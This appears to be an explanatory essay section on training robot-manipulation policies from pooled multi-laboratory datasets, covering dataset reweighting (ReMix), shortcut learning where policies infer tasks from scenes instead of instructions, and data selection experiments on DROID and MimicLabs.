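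A pause is a fairly mild problem. If the first laboratory recorded only cups and the second only drawers, the policy could identify the task from the wall alone and reach a low loss without using the instruction.

### Two ways to build a pool

The laboratories behind Open X-Embodiment each chose robots, cameras, tasks and control devices for their own experiments before their recordings were pooled. Most existing manipulation datasets were collected with VR controllers or 3D mice, as Li and colleagues note, so a laboratory's choice of device can distort its data in its own way. Some of the pooled data involved no human operator, such as a large set of grasps by Kuka arms that learned by practising.

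The DROID team planned its data collection as a single project, with identical equipment on desks that operators could wheel between rooms. Software suggested tasks at random and reminded operators to move the cameras, change the lighting or swap objects. The dataset covers 564 scenes. This approach removes most hardware differences and weakens the correlation between room and task, but the operators still differed in habits and skill.

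At laboratories with small datasets, one of the first policies trained on part of Open X-Embodiment succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than each laboratory's own method. Where the local dataset was large, the same network did worse when trained on the pooled data than when trained on local data alone, while a much larger network trained on the pooled data did about as well or better. The smaller network apparently lacked the capacity to fit all the pooled data.

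### Choosing how much of each dataset to use

If engineers drew episodes from the pool at random, the largest datasets would dominate training. *Octo* (Octo Model Team, 2024) describes an early solution for a general-purpose robot policy. The team first dropped datasets without camera images or with incompatible actions, then those that were repetitive, low in resolution or about very unusual tasks. That left 25 datasets with about 800,000 episodes. The team doubled the weight of the datasets it judged more diverse and reduced the weight of a few large, repetitive ones.

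*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) largely reused those weights to train a bigger vision-language-action model, and added DROID at 10% of the mixture. The model's accuracy at predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so the team removed DROID for the last third of training. They suggested that DROID might need a larger share or a larger model. But low accuracy could also mean that DROID's operators acted inconsistently, in which case a larger share would help less.

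Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2025), in *ReMix*, replaced judgement with a calculation that tries to separate those two explanations. It has four steps:

1. Treat each source dataset as a group. Rescale its actions to a common range and sort them into bins, so that losses from different robots are comparable.
2. Train a reference model on an ordinary mixture, and stop before it memorises the small datasets.
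3. Train a second model while adjusting the groups' weights. A group gets more weight if the second model's loss on it is well above the reference model's.
4. Average the weights over that training run, and use them to train the final policy.

With $L_i$ as the loss on group $i$ and $\alpha_i$ as its weight, the third step looks for

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\alpha\,\sum_i \alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

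The quantity in brackets is the *excess loss*. In a simple version of the update, the program multiplies each weight by the exponential of the excess loss and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The table shows one update for three datasets that start with equal weights.

| Dataset | Reference loss | Current loss | Excess | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 28% |
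| B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 46% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 25% |

Dataset A has the highest loss, but the reference model also predicted its actions poorly, perhaps because its operators were inconsistent. Dataset B gains the most weight because the reference model shows that there is still something to learn from it.

On average, policies trained with these weights did over 40% better than with uniform weights and over 20% better than with weights chosen by people. A 2024 preprint of the same work reported gains of 38% and 32%, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the mixture clearly matters a lot. The method is meant to make the policy perform well even on the dataset in the pool where it does worst. It can't directly detect an operator who is slow but predictable, and it weights whole datasets, whereas filters such as CUPID select individual demonstrations.

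### When the room gives away the task

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection. They used SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates two of the collection's real robot set-ups. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the BridgeData V2 dataset, all three policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in Google's RT-1 dataset.

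The team calls this *shortcut learning*. The policy relies on a feature irrelevant to the task, such as the background or camera angle, because that feature predicted the right action in training. The white background in the Bookshelf test caused the same problem on a small scale. A pooled dataset creates much more opportunity for shortcut learning because the laboratories have so little in common. Of the 182,158 tasks in the Open X-Embodiment data that the team analysed, only 165 appeared in more than one source dataset. Images from different sources also formed separate clusters, and even DROID was far less visually varied than common image datasets.

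To measure the problem, the team uses the mutual information between the task, $u$, and an irrelevant feature such as the viewpoint, $v$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\bar I=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Take two equally large sources that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and assume that task and viewpoint are unrelated within each. The viewpoint then reveals the source, and so does the task, which makes $I(u,v)$ exactly 1 bit. The score becomes

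$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within each source. With one task and one viewpoint per source, $C=0$ and the score is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints per source, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the score is 1/3. The viewpoint still gives away the source, but the policy then has to choose among four tasks, so it has more reason to use the instruction.

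Sharing tasks between sources makes the source harder to infer, which changing the mixture weights can't do. Suppose each of two laboratories has one viewpoint and spends half its recordings on its own task and half on a task they share. The mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5, and the score from 1 to 0.4. If the two sources have nothing in common, weights of 90% and 10% lower the mutual information to 0.47 bits, but only by nearly discarding one source.

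Xing and colleagues tested these predictions in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, trained policies on both, and then tested them with the pairings swapped. When each source had little variety and the gap between sources was large, every policy relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. All three types of policy sometimes succeeded when the viewpoints were more varied or the gap was smaller. One of the three was π0, which had been pretrained on many robots, so that pretraining had not removed the problem.

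More variety also made policies worse when it was correlated with the task. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate one for each task, cut one model's success to zero. A similar correlation can arise by accident within a single laboratory. In one Open X-Embodiment dataset, people changed the background as they went about their work, and these changes coincided with changes of task.

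The team then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras, each paired with its own object and instruction. People scored how strongly the robot followed the camera angle, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The table shows results with the pairings swapped.

| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Each object from its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0.0 | 75% |
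| The same two objects, plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding a third object seems an easy remedy, since laboratories could agree on a few tasks that all of them record. However, the experiment had two viewpoints instead of dozens of laboratories, and the extra recordings added data as well as overlap. The team also didn't identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection. The Coke can example shows that a policy can do the wrong laboratory's task, but not which part of the image triggered it.

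### Training without the instruction

If the scene already determines the task, a policy should perform it well without the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a vision-language-action model on images alone. On 24 simulated household tasks, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

A second test, on the four parts of LIBERO, shows when the instruction matters.

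| Part of LIBERO | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three parts, each scene has one task. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the images don't determine the task.

The team explains this with a bound. Let $\ell$ be the instruction, $v$ the image and $a$ the action. Then

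$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

Once the policy has the image, the instruction can add no more information about the action than the image leaves uncertain about the instruction. If every scene in a dataset has only one instruction, this limit is zero, and the training loss doesn't favour a policy that uses language. If four instructions are equally common in a scene, the limit is 2 bits.

These results show that a policy could ignore the instruction, but not that it does. The model trained with instructions scored 97.4% on Goal, so it clearly used them there. A high score on a benchmark where each scene has one task is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

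The test closest to real pooling used BridgeData V2 and the RT-1 data together. On the training data, the image-only model had an action loss of 0.13, and the ordinary model, which also received instructions, had a loss of 0.08. Lian and colleagues call these comparable, though the first is over 60% higher. In SIMPLER, whose scenes look different from the real recordings, the image-only model succeeded almost 0% of the time and the ordinary model 55.2%. Much of the ordinary model's performance in unfamiliar scenes therefore came from the instructions, even though both models fitted the training data fairly well.

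Their method, LangForce, learns to predict actions both with and without the instruction, and adds a training term that rewards

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}$$

This ratio is high when the instruction makes an action much more likely than the image alone would. The method raised success in SIMPLER to 66.5%. Changing the training loss can therefore recover some of the instruction's influence without new recordings, but it can't supply the missing combinations of scene and task.

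### Matching the pool to the task

A laboratory usually wants help with a particular task, so it may do better with part of a pooled dataset than with all of it. Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, studied this with MimicLabs, which simulates eight laboratories sharing data. They recorded about 500 human demonstrations, then used software to cut these into segments and recombine them into around a million demonstrations of over 3,000 task variants.

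In one experiment, the robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. The team trained on a few demonstrations of this task and a large shared dataset that differed from the task in one respect. The table shows the success rate when the shared data was uniform in that respect and when it was varied.

| What differed from the target task | Target data only | Plus uniform shared data | Plus shared data varied in that respect |
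|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 16.7% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Object positions | 10.0% | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Table texture | 43.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Object texture | 30.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Variety in camera and object positions mattered most, while variety in the objects' surfaces hardly mattered. This helps laboratories set priorities, since moving a camera takes less work than buying new objects. But the recordings were all derived from the same 500 demonstrations, so operators' habits barely differed between the simulated laboratories.

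The team also selected data from the full MimicLabs pool. When the task was putting a carrot in a bin, ten target demonstrations alone gave 50% success. Adding only recordings with the relevant object or skill raised this to 70%, and also matching the camera position raised it to 96.7%. Adding the rest of the pool, which lacked the relevant object or skill, lowered success to 30%, even though it had roughly ten times as many recordings as the relevant selection. Selection helped much less on some harder tasks.

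The difference was sharper on real robots. For each of six tasks, Saxena and colleagues combined 20 or 50 target demonstrations with all of DROID or with selected parts of it. They ran each policy 20 times.

| Task | Target data only | All of DROID | Same object or skill | Same, with matching camera | Same, with matching object position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a snack | 5% | 0% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
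| Put a can in a bin | 60% | 0% | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| Pour | 50% | 0% | 35% | 75% | 65% |
| Wipe a board | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| Baking | 40% | 0% | 40% | 55% | 35% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 30% | 0% | 20% | 35% | 20% |

On every task, the best selection beat the target data alone, but trying several selections makes the best one look better than it is. For the marker, the gain was a single extra success. The average success rates, which are more reliable, were 40% with target data alone, 37% after adding recordings of the same object or skill, and 62.5% when the camera position also matched.

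The six results of exactly 0% are weak evidence against using DROID as a whole. The team observed erratic, imprecise movements and blamed too much variety, but this many zeros suggest that something in the training recipe also went wrong. When Khazatsky and colleagues tested DROID in 2024, adding it to a small target dataset improved performance on average. They drew half of each training batch from the target task so that the pooled data didn't outweigh the few local demonstrations.

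Selecting the data also took considerable work. The team had to identify the objects in DROID's recordings, label their colours with a vision-language model, and estimate their positions from where the gripper closed. Laboratories could make this much easier by recording these details when they collect the data.

### A varied pool that helped

π0.7 provides the best evidence that a large, mixed dataset can produce more than a collection of local routines. Its training data includes many types of robot, homes as well as laboratories, open-source datasets and videos of people. The variety itself must have been valuable, since deleting the most varied tasks did far more harm in the test by Ai and colleagues than deleting as much data at random.

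The team also tested instructions that went against the habits in the data, which a policy would fail to follow if it took its task entirely from the scene. In the recordings, operators always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub, so the team asked the robot to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when they had only collected data for the opposite direction. π0.7 did much better on both tasks than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat the familiar behaviour.

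However, the policy succeeded at the microwave task only with help from a second model, which used the instruction to generate pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That model had learned from large collections of web images and videos, so robot data alone may not have been enough to overcome the habit.

π0.7 could also adapt a skill to another robot. Most of its clothes-folding data came from small two-armed robots, and none came from a larger pair of industrial arms. Using generated pictures, it folded shirts on the larger arms with an 80% success rate. Ten experienced operators, also trying the task on those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators had usually tilted the smaller robot's gripper to grasp the cloth, but π0.7 grasped it from straight above on the larger arms, which suited them better. It had therefore learned more than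 which movements belonged to which robot.

These results are consistent with the shortcut experiments. One company controlled much of the data collection, and the labels for speed, quality and mistakes could explain differences that the policy might otherwise have linked to the room. The test of variety also removed varied tasks rather than laboratories. A policy should learn to use instructions from a pool of many tasks in overlapping scenes, but it might not if the pool combines many laboratories with separate tasks.

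### Varying only the number of laboratories

None of these experiments measured whether a policy learns a laboratory's pauses and other operating habits along with its scenes. Testing this would require varying the number of laboratories while keeping the quality and amount of data fixed. Researchers could train on 8,000 episodes from one, two, four or eight laboratories, with the same tasks and spread of operator skill, then repeat the experiment with each task recorded at only one laboratory. If adding laboratories improved performance in a new room in the first experiment but not the second, having laboratories record the same tasks would matter more than the number of laboratories.

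Demonstrators at half of the laboratories could also pause for two seconds before every placement. A policy that averaged the laboratories' habits would pause about half the time everywhere, while one that recognised the laboratories would pause in nearly every attempt at some and almost never at the others. Swapping the backdrops and camera positions would show whether the room had triggered the pause. This would be fairly easy with a simulated pool such as MimicLabs, because a computer could insert the pauses into recordings from four of its eight scenes.
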